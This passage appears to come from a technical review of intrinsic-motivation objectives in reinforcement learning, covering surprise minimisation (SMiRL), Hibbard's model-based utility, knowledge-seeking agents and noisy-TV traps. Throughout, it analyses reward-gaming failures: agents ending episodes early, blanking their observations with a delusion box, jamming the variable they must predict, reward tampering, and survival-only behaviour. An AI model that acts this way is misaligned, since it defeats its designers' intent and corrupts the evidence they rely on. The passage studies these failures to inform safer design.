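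After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly and without losing, about as well as the agent trained on the task reward. The novelty-seeking agents built ever more varied piles of blocks and got worse at the game. In Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. The SMiRL robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas the novelty-seeking robots jumped off.

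An environment can be unstable without being random. In one task, the robot stood on a platform that moved backwards at a steady 1 metre per second, so it had to keep moving to stay on. SMiRL learned to jump forward, but it needed an added novelty reward to develop a good walking gait.

To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited. These are averages over three runs, and lower numbers mean more familiar states:

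| Environment | Random actions | Novelty-seeking (RND) | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid (Atari) | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

(Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, because a probability density can exceed 1. The rows use different kinds of observation, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

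In Tetris and DefendTheLine, random actions led to about as much variety as seeking novelty, and SMiRL had to learn to reduce it. In Berzerk, random actions already led to about as little variety as SMiRL could achieve. In River Raid, SMiRL ended up with slightly more entropy than random actions, so it failed even at its own objective. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

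They also gave the agent some expectations in advance by adding chosen states to its history. When they added a picture of a Tetris board with a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the pattern. For a robot that also received a task reward for walking, adding eight recordings of walking sped up learning and reduced falls. This resembles the example with nine sightings of light and one of darkness. The added states act as a goal, but their influence fades as the agent gains its own experience.

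Designers can also add a small SMiRL reward to a task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this for an agent that sets energy prices. The best weight on the SMiRL reward was about 0.12, and energy use became steadier. With a mixed reward, an agent gains from avoiding surprise only if it doesn't lose too much task reward by doing so.

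### Ending the game early

In the Doom scenarios, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris, the agent could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, which also kept entropy low. To discourage this, the researchers cleared the board after a loss but let the episode and the agent's history continue.

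The agent may have another reason to lose at Tetris. Its reward is a log probability, which is never above zero, so each further step either lowers its total reward or leaves it unchanged. Ending the episode avoids those losses.

The agents saw real states of the game and didn't interfere with the reward, so this was closer to the boat that circled for points than to wireheading. But it shows that the good Tetris play depended on removing an easier way to avoid surprise. The robot results seem more robust. When Berseth and colleagues repeated those tasks with episodes of fixed length, SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, though it struggled on the treadmill.

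### Switching between order and novelty

A surprise-minimising agent has no reason to act in an environment that is already predictable. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) demonstrated this with an unchanging maze, where the surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still while a surprise-seeking agent explored and reached the goal. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, by contrast, the surprise-minimising agent caught the butterflies, which stopped them from moving, and the surprise-seeking agent avoided them.

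Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards at the start of each episode. Earlier methods had alternated between them on a fixed schedule. This one uses a bandit algorithm, which tries both options and increasingly picks the one with better feedback. The feedback measures how far the agent moved the entropy of its states away from what random actions produce:

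feedback = |agent's entropy − random agent's entropy| / |random agent's entropy|

If random actions give an entropy of 10, an agent that lowers it to 9 scores 0.1 and one that raises it to 14 scores 0.4, so the algorithm would learn to prefer seeking surprise in that environment.

Over five runs in each environment, the adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris, and did well at both. In the large butterfly field, it learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. But in a small field, it learned to seek surprise and therefore avoided the butterflies. Random movement already caught most of them there, so catching them made little difference to the entropy. The feedback rewards the behaviour that differs most from random behaviour, whether or not it is useful.

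Results on standard games were mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's reward. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the game's reward had about the same entropy as one acting at random, so controlling entropy did little to guide play.

### Agents that couldn't close their eyes

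None of the tasks in these two papers let the agent block or rewrite its sensors. The agents could move blocks, players or robot joints, but they always saw the result. The closest to a dark room is another of Berseth and colleagues' tasks, a haunted house where the agent succeeds by finding a safe room that enemies can't enter and staying there. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. With an added reward for visiting new places, the agent learned to look for the doors, accepting more surprise at first in return for much less later.

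Tetris could easily be given a button that makes the board look empty. The game starts with an empty board, so an agent that held the button down from the first step would see the same board throughout. Its observations would have zero entropy, compared with the 5.2 that SMiRL achieved by playing well. Clearing the board after each loss wouldn't prevent this, because the game would continue unseen. An ideal surprise-minimising agent would therefore hold the button down, although a trained one might not discover this strategy.

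The adaptive agent's feedback has the same weakness. Suppose random actions give an entropy of 10 bits, and the agent can rewrite a picture made of 100 black or white cells. Keeping the picture blank would reduce the entropy to 0 and earn feedback of 1. Setting every cell by a fair coin toss at each step would raise the entropy to 100 bits and earn 9. The formula measures the agent's control over what it observes, and rewriting the picture gives it more control than any action in the game could.

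The button would be most valuable in unstable environments, which are also where SMiRL did best without a button. In the maze, it would barely help the agent, because standing still already keeps the picture the same.

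## Rewarding accurate beliefs about hidden states of the environment

An agent benefits from pressing a button that makes a Tetris board look empty only if its reward depends on how the board looks. An agent rewarded for knowing whether a door out of view is locked has no reason to press such a button, because a fake image doesn't help it find out about the door.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) likewise treats epistemic utility as a function of a set of beliefs and the true state of the world. But if the designer uses a sensor to check whether the door is locked, the agent can gain reward by tampering with the sensor.

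Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way around this in *Model-based Utility Functions* and developed it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. His agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility depends on the variables in that model instead of on the raw observations.

### Utility computed from a model

The model is a program that can include random steps and has internal variables, some of which may never appear in the observations. Given a history *h*, the agent picks the program *q* that maximizes P(*h* | *q*) × 2^−length, which balances how well the program fits the history against its length. AIXI keeps every program that is consistent with the history, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the best one.

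That program could have produced the same history through different sequences of internal states. The agent uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each sequence *z*, and averages the utility over them:

*u*(*h*) = sum over *z* of P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_*q*(*h*, *z*)

If the utility is 1 when the door is locked and 0 otherwise, and the model assigns probability 0.8 to the door being locked, then *u*(*h*) is 0.8.

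Hibbard's utility function is still a function of the agent's history, but that history includes actions as well as observations. Two histories might contain the same pictures of a locked door, taken by a working camera in one and programmed by the agent in the other. A reward that depends only on observations is the same for both. Hibbard's agent has learned what the programming action does, so it doesn't treat the programmed pictures as evidence about the door.

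Hibbard got the idea from introspection. While writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and so judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film would change his beliefs about a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs.

### Three variables and a blindfold

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* works through an environment with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, which change at every step:

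- *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, this result is reversed.
- *r* takes the previous value of *s*.
- *v* takes the previous value of *r*.

The agent normally sees *s* and *v* but not *r*. It also has a switch, *b*, that replaces what it sees with two values of its own choosing, so the switch works as a small delusion box. Another action, *a*, serves as a guess about *r*. None of the agent's actions affects *s*, *r* or *v*.

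The designer can't mention *r* by name, because the agent has not yet learned a model that contains it. Hibbard's utility function therefore gives 1 if *a* equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. The agent first learns the model during a training period, under a different utility function, and then switches to this one.

The agent can infer a variable it never sees from patterns in its observations. Apart from the occasional reversals, these observations usually repeat every seven steps. Within this cycle, *s* true and *v* false is followed at one point by both being false and at another by both being true, so the next observation must depend on something besides the current one. The cycle usually continues when the agent blocks its view for a few steps, so this extra information must be stored in the environment. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 combinations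 of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

Once the agent has its model, the utility depends on the inferred *r*, not the actual one. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that *r* is true and the agent guesses "true", its utility is 0.8 even if *r* is actually false. In effect, the agent earns its own confidence in its best guess. With a correct model, its average confidence matches the proportion of guesses it gets right, and the only way to raise either is to know more about *r*. (An agent that could edit its own beliefs would have another way.)

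Proposition 6.1 in the book states that this agent will never switch *b* on. The next *r* is a copy of the current *s*, so an agent that can see *s* knows what *r* will be. If it blocks its view for one step, it can still calculate *s* from earlier values, but the calculation is wrong one time in a hundred, so its confidence in the next *r* falls to 0.99. If it stays blind, more reversals may have happened without its knowledge, and its confidence falls to 0.96 after 7 steps, 0.72 after 70 and almost exactly 0.5 after 700. Being blind has no offsetting benefit, because the utility doesn't depend on what the agent sees. An agent that looks at least one step ahead will therefore leave the switch off.

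Hibbard's proof gives 0.99 for an agent that can see and 0.5 for one that can't. The 0.99 appears to be a slip, since his equations make the next *r* an exact copy of a variable the agent can see. The figures for 7, 70 and 700 steps follow from the same equations. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, but the incentive to keep looking is small. The agent loses only 0.01 by closing its eyes for one step, so even a slight saving in energy could make it worthwhile.

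### How often the agent has to look

A simpler example separates the effect of randomness from the details of Hibbard's rules. Suppose the environment contains one hidden bit, which is either 0 or 1 and flips with a fixed probability at each step. The agent looks at the bit once and then goes blind. This is its probability of naming the current bit correctly:

| Steps since the last look | Flips with probability 0.1 | Flips with probability 0.01 | Never flips |
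|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 |

The prediction-seeking agent would make the opposite choice whenever the bit can flip, because a delusion box would spare it the errors.

An agent with a question about the bit may look at it only occasionally. Suppose it has to name the bit at every step, and it gains 1 point for each correct answer and loses 0.2 points for each look. It does best by looking every second step if the bit flips with probability 0.1 per step, and every seventh step if the probability is 0.01. If the bit never flips, the agent should look only once.

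Hibbard's other example has the same feature. The agent has to predict the next value of a bit that it can see. A fair coin toss sets the bit's value for four steps at a time. An agent that always looks gets three of every four predictions right and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. One that never looks averages 0.5. Hibbard concludes that the agent won't delude itself, but he compares only always looking with never looking. Under his rules, an agent that looks once after each toss also averages 0.875, so it would lose nothing by blocking its view for the other three steps.

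Hibbard recognises that if the environment is deterministic, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to predict it, so further observation adds nothing to the agent's utility. In his three-variable example, replacing 0.99 with 1 would make the cycle exact. Once the agent knew the current point in the cycle, it could stop observing forever and still guess every *r* correctly. Hibbard answers that the real universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

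Even in the deterministic case, the agent has no reason to block its view, because it would score the same either way. If it is only 99.9% sure whether a door is locked, it still has a slight reason to look, because only a real observation can remove the remaining doubt.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt

The incentive to look follows from a general theorem. Suppose a proper scoring rule applies to the agent's answer to a fixed question, and the agent can examine some evidence without penalty before answering. Then examining the evidence can't worsen the score the agent expects.

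To see why, suppose the agent observes some evidence and updates its probability. Because the score is proper, the agent now expects to score at least as well by reporting the new probability as by reporting the old one. This holds whatever the evidence turns out to be, so it also holds on average, and the agent can work this out before it looks.

For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that the door is locked, which gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. It can consult a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reads "locked", the agent's probability rises to 0.97 and its expected penalty falls to 0.03. If the sensor reads "unlocked", the probability falls to 0.69 and the expected penalty rises to 0.21. The agent gives a "locked" reading a probability of 74%, so consulting the sensor lowers its expected penalty from 0.09 to about 0.075 on average, even though an "unlocked"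 reading would leave it less certain than before.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove the stronger result that, under certain conditions, Bayes' rule is the only way of responding to evidence that maximises expected epistemic utility. Ignoring the evidence is another possible response, and it leaves the agent with the same beliefs as not looking, so looking and updating has at least as much expected epistemic utility as not looking. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) notes that the Brier score has the property Greaves and Wallace's theorem needs. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, also concludes that the expected epistemic value of learning can't be negative, provided that epistemic value meets a requirement he calls stability.

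The Ramsey–Good theorem is an older result about practical decisions. As Oddie (1997) explains in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, doing a free experiment before choosing is never worse in expectation than choosing immediately, and it is better only if some result could change the choice. Oddie extends this to purely cognitive value, where an experiment can be worth doing because it might change what someone thinks.

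The difference matters for Hibbard's utility function, which rewards a guess. In the door example, the agent would guess "locked" whatever the sensor read, so one look is worth nothing to it. Two independent readings of "unlocked" would bring its probability down to 0.36 and change its guess, so it would still have a reason to look if it could look twice. The Brier score makes even a single look worthwhile, because it rewards the agent for getting the probability right. A designer who wants the agent to keep looking should therefore score its probabilities, not its guesses. (This comparison is not in Hibbard's work.)

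The theorem assumes that looking is free and that the agent expects to update by Bayes' rule. Schoenfield (2017) points out that Greaves and Wallace's argument presupposes that any body of information amounts to a proposition on which the agent can update. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* extends the result to uncertain evidence, with an additional assumption. The improvement is only what the agent expects given its current beliefs, so looking may make its beliefs less accurate if the agent trusts a broken sensor.

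The theorem also requires the question to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover the prediction-seeking agent, which can choose what it will have to predict. An agent with a question about the door can't make that question easier by changing what its camera shows.

### Deterministic but still uncertain

Hibbard contrasts stochastic and deterministic environments a little too sharply. An agent needs to keep observing as long as it is uncertain about something that observation could reveal, and it can remain uncertain for a long time even in a deterministic environment.

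In one example, a hidden number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step, dropping its whole-number part whenever it reaches 1 or more. At each step, the agent has to say whether the number is at least one half. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and the first digit after the point gives the answer. If the agent measures the number to 20 binary digits and then can no longer observe it, it gets 20 answers right. After that, it has no information about the digits it needs, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

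Nothing in this environment is random. The unknown digits are like the face of the coin in the sealed box, except that there is always another one to learn. A large environment has a similar effect even if it isn't chaotic. An agent with questions about every room in a building has a reason to keep visiting rooms until it has seen them all, but no reason to revisit a room where nothing changes.

An agent can also stop looking too early. Suppose a bit flips with probability 0.001 per step and the agent trains for 500 steps. The agent has a 61% chance of seeing no flips. Hibbard's agent would then choose the model in which the bit never flips, because that program is shorter and fits the history perfectly. Under this model, looking has no value. If the agent stops looking, its real accuracy will drift towards one half while its utility stays at 1, and it won't receive the evidence that could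 correct it. An agent that kept some probability on other models, as AIXI does, would still see some value in looking.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his approach needs an accurate model. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He is right, but most such mistakes have consequences that the agent could notice and learn from. Mistakenly believing that there is nothing left to observe removes the agent's reason to check.

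*Model-based Utility Functions* suggests a partial remedy. After training, the agent could alternate between its main utility function and the training one, depending on how accurate its predictions are. The training periods would make it observe its environment again. But if the training function rewards seeking knowledge, that reward, rather than the one for accuracy, would keep the agent observing.

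### Freezing the answer

The agent can't make its question easier to answer by blocking the camera, but it might by changing the world. If it earns a reward for knowing whether a door is locked, and people keep locking and unlocking the door, the agent could weld the door shut.

Hibbard's example excludes this possibility because, to keep the mathematics simple, he let none of the agent's actions affect the three environment variables. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show why this restriction matters. They draw diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence, and look for paths from an agent's action to its reward. In one example, the agent can influence an observation but not the variable that the observation is about, so its only possible reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.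 If there were also a path from the action through the variable to the reward, the agent might have a reason to control the variable.

Suppose the agent has to predict the hidden bit one step ahead, and the bit flips with probability 0.1. Watching the bit gives the agent an accuracy of 0.9. If it can jam the bit so that it never flips again, its accuracy rises to 1, a gain of 100 correct answers over 1,000 steps. It then has no reason to keep watching. Hibbard's argument works only when the environment is stochastic, and jamming the bit makes it deterministic.

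This isn't wireheading, because the agent hasn't interfered with its sensors and its belief about the bit is true. But the door is now welded, and the agent still ends up disengaged.

The agent's incentive to jam depends on what the designer asks. If the agent has to name the current bit and can look without penalty, it is always right and gains nothing by jamming. If each look reduces its reward by 0.2, its best average without jamming is 0.85, so jamming gains it 0.15 per step. Asking about events from before the agent was switched on would prevent jamming completely, but the agent might eventually learn all it could about them and stop looking. The safest questions are about things that keep changing and that the agent can't influence, such as the weather.

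### Finding the right variable

The designer also has to identify the relevant variable in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. In the three-variable example, it is enough to describe *r* as the variable the agent doesn't observe. Hibbard admits that such a description might match no variable, or more than one.

Matching the utility function to the wrong variable can reverse the result. In the coin-toss example, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", by which Hibbard means the bit itself. If it referred to the agent's observation of the bit instead, the agent could block its view, set the observation to whatever it had predicted, and earn 1 at every step instead of 0.875. (Hibbard doesn't consider this mistake, but the result follows from his equations.) A robot's model might similarly contain one variable for whether the door is locked and another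 for what the door sensor shows. The two would nearly always agree during training, so it would be easy to pick the wrong one.

*Model-based Utility Functions* distinguishes three levels of prior knowledge a designer can have about the environment. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the utility function can refer to its variables directly. If the designer knows nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. Designers' knowledge of the physical world falls between these extremes. For this case, Hibbard suggests that designers could describe people and objects using text, images or sounds, and that the agent could match these descriptions to parts of its model. He leaves the details of matching to research on recognition. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring for a match.

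Everitt and Hutter's earlier objection to utility functions over states applies here too, because the model may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues add that if the reward function misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs, the agent could exploit the error by getting into situations that lead it to hold those beliefs.

### Does the argument generalise?

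Everitt and colleagues call Hibbard's idea creative but object that he shows how it solves the delusion box problem only in specific cases. Hibbard had already acknowledged that he gave examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard does give a general reason in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which is that agents "need to sharpen the probabilities" in the formula for utility, and must keep observing to do so. This is right for an agent that has to guess a hidden variable, but not for every model-based utility function. One of his own suggestions is a utility of 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. Suppose the agent believes that John is healthy with probability 0.9, so its utility is 0.9. A perfect medical test would change this to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 0 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.9, so sharpening the probabilities doesn't raise the agent's expected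 utility.

For an agent that cares about John's health, the test is worth doing only if the result could affect what the agent does. Suppose it has a drug that would cure John if he is ill but make him ill if he is healthy. Without the test, its best option is to leave him alone, which has an expected value of 0.9. The test lets it give him the drug only when he needs it, which raises the expected value to 1. This is another instance of the Ramsey–Good theorem. The agent has no reason to fake its observations, since this wouldn't change its beliefs about John, but it will keep seeking information about him only if there is something it can do for him. An agent rewarded for the accuracy of its beliefs about John would want the test even if it had no drug.

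Everitt and colleagues go beyond Hibbard's examples by stating conditions under which his approach works. They call the approach a belief-based reward, because the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. It solves the problem of tampered observations if the reward function can accurately infer from those beliefs whether the agent has completed its task. This requires the beliefs to represent progress on the task. In a stochastic or unknown environment, they will do so only if the observations sometimes reveal that progress. Everitt and colleagues also design the agent to plan as if it will always keep its current predictive model, so that it has no reason to manipulate the model.

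One example is a grid world where an agent has to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. An agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees does best by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area. However, a model trained to predict observations does better if it tracks the real diamonds, because they will be visible again if the view clears. A reward based on the model's beliefs about the real diamonds can therefore encourage the agent to move them.

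The example works only if the agent can clear its view. If the fakes were permanent, the real diamonds under them might never affect another observation, and training the model to predict observations would not teach it to keep track of those diamonds.

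## Rewarding surprise, and why random noise traps the agent

An agent rewarded for being right can often get more reward by making its observations simpler or its question easier. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because it does best when it observes things it considered improbable.

Let ρ(*h*) be the probability that the agent's prior assigns to the history *h*, given the agent's actions. The agent's utility is −ρ(*h*), so a history that was certain in advance has utility −1 and a very improbable one almost 0. Only the utility exactly *m* steps ahead counts, but because ρ(*h*) covers the whole history, that utility reflects everything the agent will have observed by then.

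A second version of the agent uses −log₂ ρ(*h*), the total surprise of the history in bits, as its utility. Both versions value a plan by weighting the utility of each possible history by its probability. For the first version, this gives minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is called the Square agent. For the second, it gives the entropy of the history, and this version is called the Shannon agent, after the founder of information theory. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also call it entropy-seeking.

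The two versions can rank actions differently. Suppose one action leads to either of two equally likely observations. Another leads to a familiar observation with probability 3/4 and otherwise to one of 1,024 equally likely ones. The Square agent prefers the first action (−0.50 compared with −0.56), while the Shannon agent prefers the second (3.3 bits compared with 1). The Shannon agent's utility also has no upper limit. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that this is a problem for a planner that samples possible futures, because the programmer has to choose an arbitrary upper bound.

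### Surprise as a sign of knowledge

In a deterministic environment, ρ(*h*) is the combined prior weight of the programs that would have produced the history *h*. The agent can lower it only by observing something that some of those programs predicted incorrectly, so every surprise rules out some of them.

The three candidate programs A, B and C again have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Pressing the first button turns on the light under A and B but not under C. A second button turns on the light only under A. The expected surprise is 0.81 bits for the first button and 1 bit for the second, so the Shannon agent presses the second.

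The second button is also the more informative choice. The agent starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which program is true. This falls to an average of 0.69 bits if it presses the first button and 0.5 bits if it presses the second. In both cases the reduction equals the expected surprise. The same holds for any set of deterministic programs, because an agent that knew the true program would never be surprised.

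In the earlier example of a deterministic environment with a prior probability of 2^−20, an agent can experience at most 20 bits of surprise in total. The surprise-seeking agent tries to collect these bits, while the prediction-seeking agent tries to avoid them. Once the surprise-seeking agent can predict everything, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

A reward-maximising agent has to choose between exploring and collecting the rewards it already knows about. Orseau points out in the MIRI interview that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this dilemma, because it gains utility by exploring. It has no reason to stop exploring while it still has something to learn.

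### What the 2011 theorem guarantees

Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Leike and Hutter restate the result to say that, in every deterministic environment a program can compute, the value of the agent's policy converges to that of the best possible policy. In the long run, the agent therefore explores as well as possible. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring before overcoming the bias in its prior.

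The horizon matters because an agent can put off learning. Suppose the only thing left to discover is inside a sealed box, which the agent can open in one step, and only its utility ten steps ahead counts. Opening the box now is worth the same as opening it at the next step, since the agent will have seen inside by then either way. If its tie-breaking rule favours waiting, it waits. At the next step it looks ten steps ahead again and faces the same tie, so it may never open the box. Counting the utility at every step up to the tenth would make it open the box immediately. (Orseau's abstract doesn't contain this example, but it follows from the horizon that Ring and Orseau use.)

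The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will understand its whole environment. Leike and Hutter say that an information-seeking agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, but they don't say this of a surprise-seeking agent.

### Why the agent leaves the delusion box alone

Ring and Orseau state in their Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". This agent knows the true environment when it plans, but its utility still depends on the ordinary prior, so it gains utility from observations that are improbable under that prior.

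Suppose the prior gives a combined weight of 1/16 to all environments that contain a delusion box, and a weight of 2^−20 to the true one. If the agent programs the box to show a fixed pattern, it will see that pattern in every environment with a box. The pattern can therefore rule out only the environments without one, which lowers ρ(*h*) to 1/16 at best, for 4 bits of surprise. The box can't produce any more surprise after that, because the agent knows what its program will show. Observations from the inner environment can lower ρ(*h*) to 2^−20, which adds up to 16 more bits, so the agent has to let them through.

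The word "consistently" is necessary because an agent might try the box once to find out that it exists, which is also knowledge. The agent could even leave the box set to swap black and white in every picture, because it could still work out the original picture.

Apart from its restriction to deterministic environments, the argument has two weaknesses. First, it concerns an agent that already knows the environment, and Ring and Orseau only say they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Second, the agent has a reason to leave the box alone only while observing the world can still lower ρ(*h*). Once ρ(*h*) reaches its minimum, which could take a very long time in a complex environment, looking at a fixed pattern is worth as much as looking at the world.

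The same reasoning applies when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximising agent may then act only to survive, because it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. A knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, but it gains nothing from survival alone. They illustrate this with a related agent that scores 1 whenever its prediction is wrong. If it stayed safe in a place it could predict perfectly, it would score 0 at every step.

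### Noise never runs out

Suppose the agent can watch someone toss a fair coin. Each toss halves ρ(*h*) and adds 1 bit of surprise, no matter how many tosses the agent has already seen. After 20 tosses, ρ(*h*) is as low as it would be if the agent had learned everything in the deterministic example, but the agent has learned nothing new about the coin. A screen with 1,000 pixels that each turn black or white at random gives the Shannon agent 1,000 bits of surprise per frame, 50 times as much as the whole deterministic example.

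Learning removes the part of expected surprise that comes from wrong beliefs, which Waghmare and Ziegel call divergence, but not the part that comes from randomness itself, which they call entropy. In a stochastic environment, an agent rewarded for surprise therefore eventually earns the most by finding the most random thing it can and watching it.

The Square agent has the same preference, but it is much weaker. After 20 bits of surprise, the agent's utility is within a millionth of the maximum, so watching static can add almost nothing, and a tiny penalty would prevent it. But a small penalty would also stop the agent from exploring, because after only ten bits of surprise, everything left to discover could add less than 0.001 to its utility.

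The agent's conclusions from the noise depend on which environments it considers possible. If they include a fair coin and the agent already believes the coin is fair, the tosses rule out nothing. But Ring and Orseau's agent considers only deterministic programs, so it can't recognise that the coin is random. It keeps eliminating programs that predicted a toss wrongly, but the ones that remain are never any better at predicting the next toss.

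Orseau accepts in the MIRI interview that the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and adds that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that simulated Square and Shannon agents stayed beside a random source. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau et al. replaced surprise with information gain so that the agent would no longer treat noise as information.

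Uncertainty about whether the environment will continue can also produce empty surprise. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with two actions and two equally likely candidate environments. The first action produces 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so the result would tell the agent which one it is in, but there is only a 10% chance that the environment produces anything. The second action has a 50% chance of producing a result, but that result is 0 in both environments.

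The agent therefore gives a probability of 0.05 to each result of the first action, and these add 0.43 bits to its score. The single result of the second action adds 0.5 bits, so the agent chooses the action it can't learn anything from. This happens because the formula leaves out the case where the environment ends, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. Leike and Hutter rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the first action worth 1 bit and the second worth nothing.

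### Curious agents and a television

Pathak and colleagues trained agents on a practical version of this reward in 2017. Their curiosity module, ICM, rewards an agent for errors in predicting the consequences of its own actions. (ICM is one of the novelty-seeking methods that Berseth and colleagues compared with SMiRL.) A neural network predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action, and the agent's reward is the squared error. The network trains on the same experience, so the reward for familiar situations gradually disappears.

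In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the game's score from the agents, and also the signal that an episode had ended, because it too can reveal something about the task. They compared several ways of simplifying the image before the network predicts it. The most successful kept the features that help identify which action the agent just took. With these features, curious agents scored higher than randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% when the features came from an untrained random network.

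Curiosity worked well partly because of how people design games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. As the agent hits more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life resets the bricks to the familiar starting pattern, so the agent tries to stay alive.

But Burda and colleagues also found that if the agent itself is the source of randomness, "it can reward itself without making any actual progress". They demonstrated this in a 3D maze with a television that the agent could control. Features that identify the agent's action can filter out some irrelevant noise, such as leaves moving in the wind. But they are less likely to filter out a screen that changes when the agent presses a button, because the change shows which action the agent took.

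*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a simpler test in a grid world, with layouts such as a chain of six rooms. One action, called "done", turned on a noisy television that replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random integers. Without the television, an agent rewarded for squared prediction error visited more of the grid than one with no curiosity reward. Adding the television made it visit far fewer places. An agent whose reward discounted the noise explored almost as well with the television as without it.

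The television was always one action away and filled half the view, so this was an extreme test, like the grid worlds that put an enormous reward a few squares from the agent. It shows that a trained agent can find the trap, but not how often agents would encounter one in an ordinary environment. The Atari results suggest that an environment can contain many surprises without stopping the agent from making progress.

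These experiments also blur the line between deterministic and stochastic environments. A computer's "random" integers normally come from a deterministic program called a pseudo-random number generator. An ideal agent could in principle work out which program it was and lose interest in the television. A small neural network can't, so to the agent the integers might as well be random. Even in a fully deterministic world, an agent with limited abilities can get stuck on something too complicated for it to predict. (None of these papers makes this argument.)

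### Do people get stuck too?

Researchers had long believed that people aren't trapped by the noisy television. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a maze of 61 images. Each image had three disks under it, and clicking one took the participant to another image. Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

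Six images formed a path to the goals, two were traps that set people back, and 50 belonged to a random region that contained no rewards. From the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a random image in this region. There, two of the three disks led to another random image and the third always led back to the path. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose one goal that the path would nearly always reach, leaving about a one in 100 million chance of reaching either of the others. After the first round, some people had therefore already found the best goal, while others could still hope for a better one.

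The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. In the four later rounds, participants with a less valuable goal searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region. The 21 people who had found only the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking, since they couldn't know that the better goals were practically out of reach. But they showed no sign of searching less from round to round, though the evidence for this was modest (a Bayes factor of 3.7). Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although they had nothing to gain.

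Participants weren't simply lost. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four computer models to people's choices. All four sought money, and three also had a curiosity reward:

- Novelty was higher the less often the agent had visited an image.
- Surprise was higher the less likely the agent had considered that image, given the previous image and the disk it chose.
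- Information gain measured how much the agent changed its estimates of where each disk leads.

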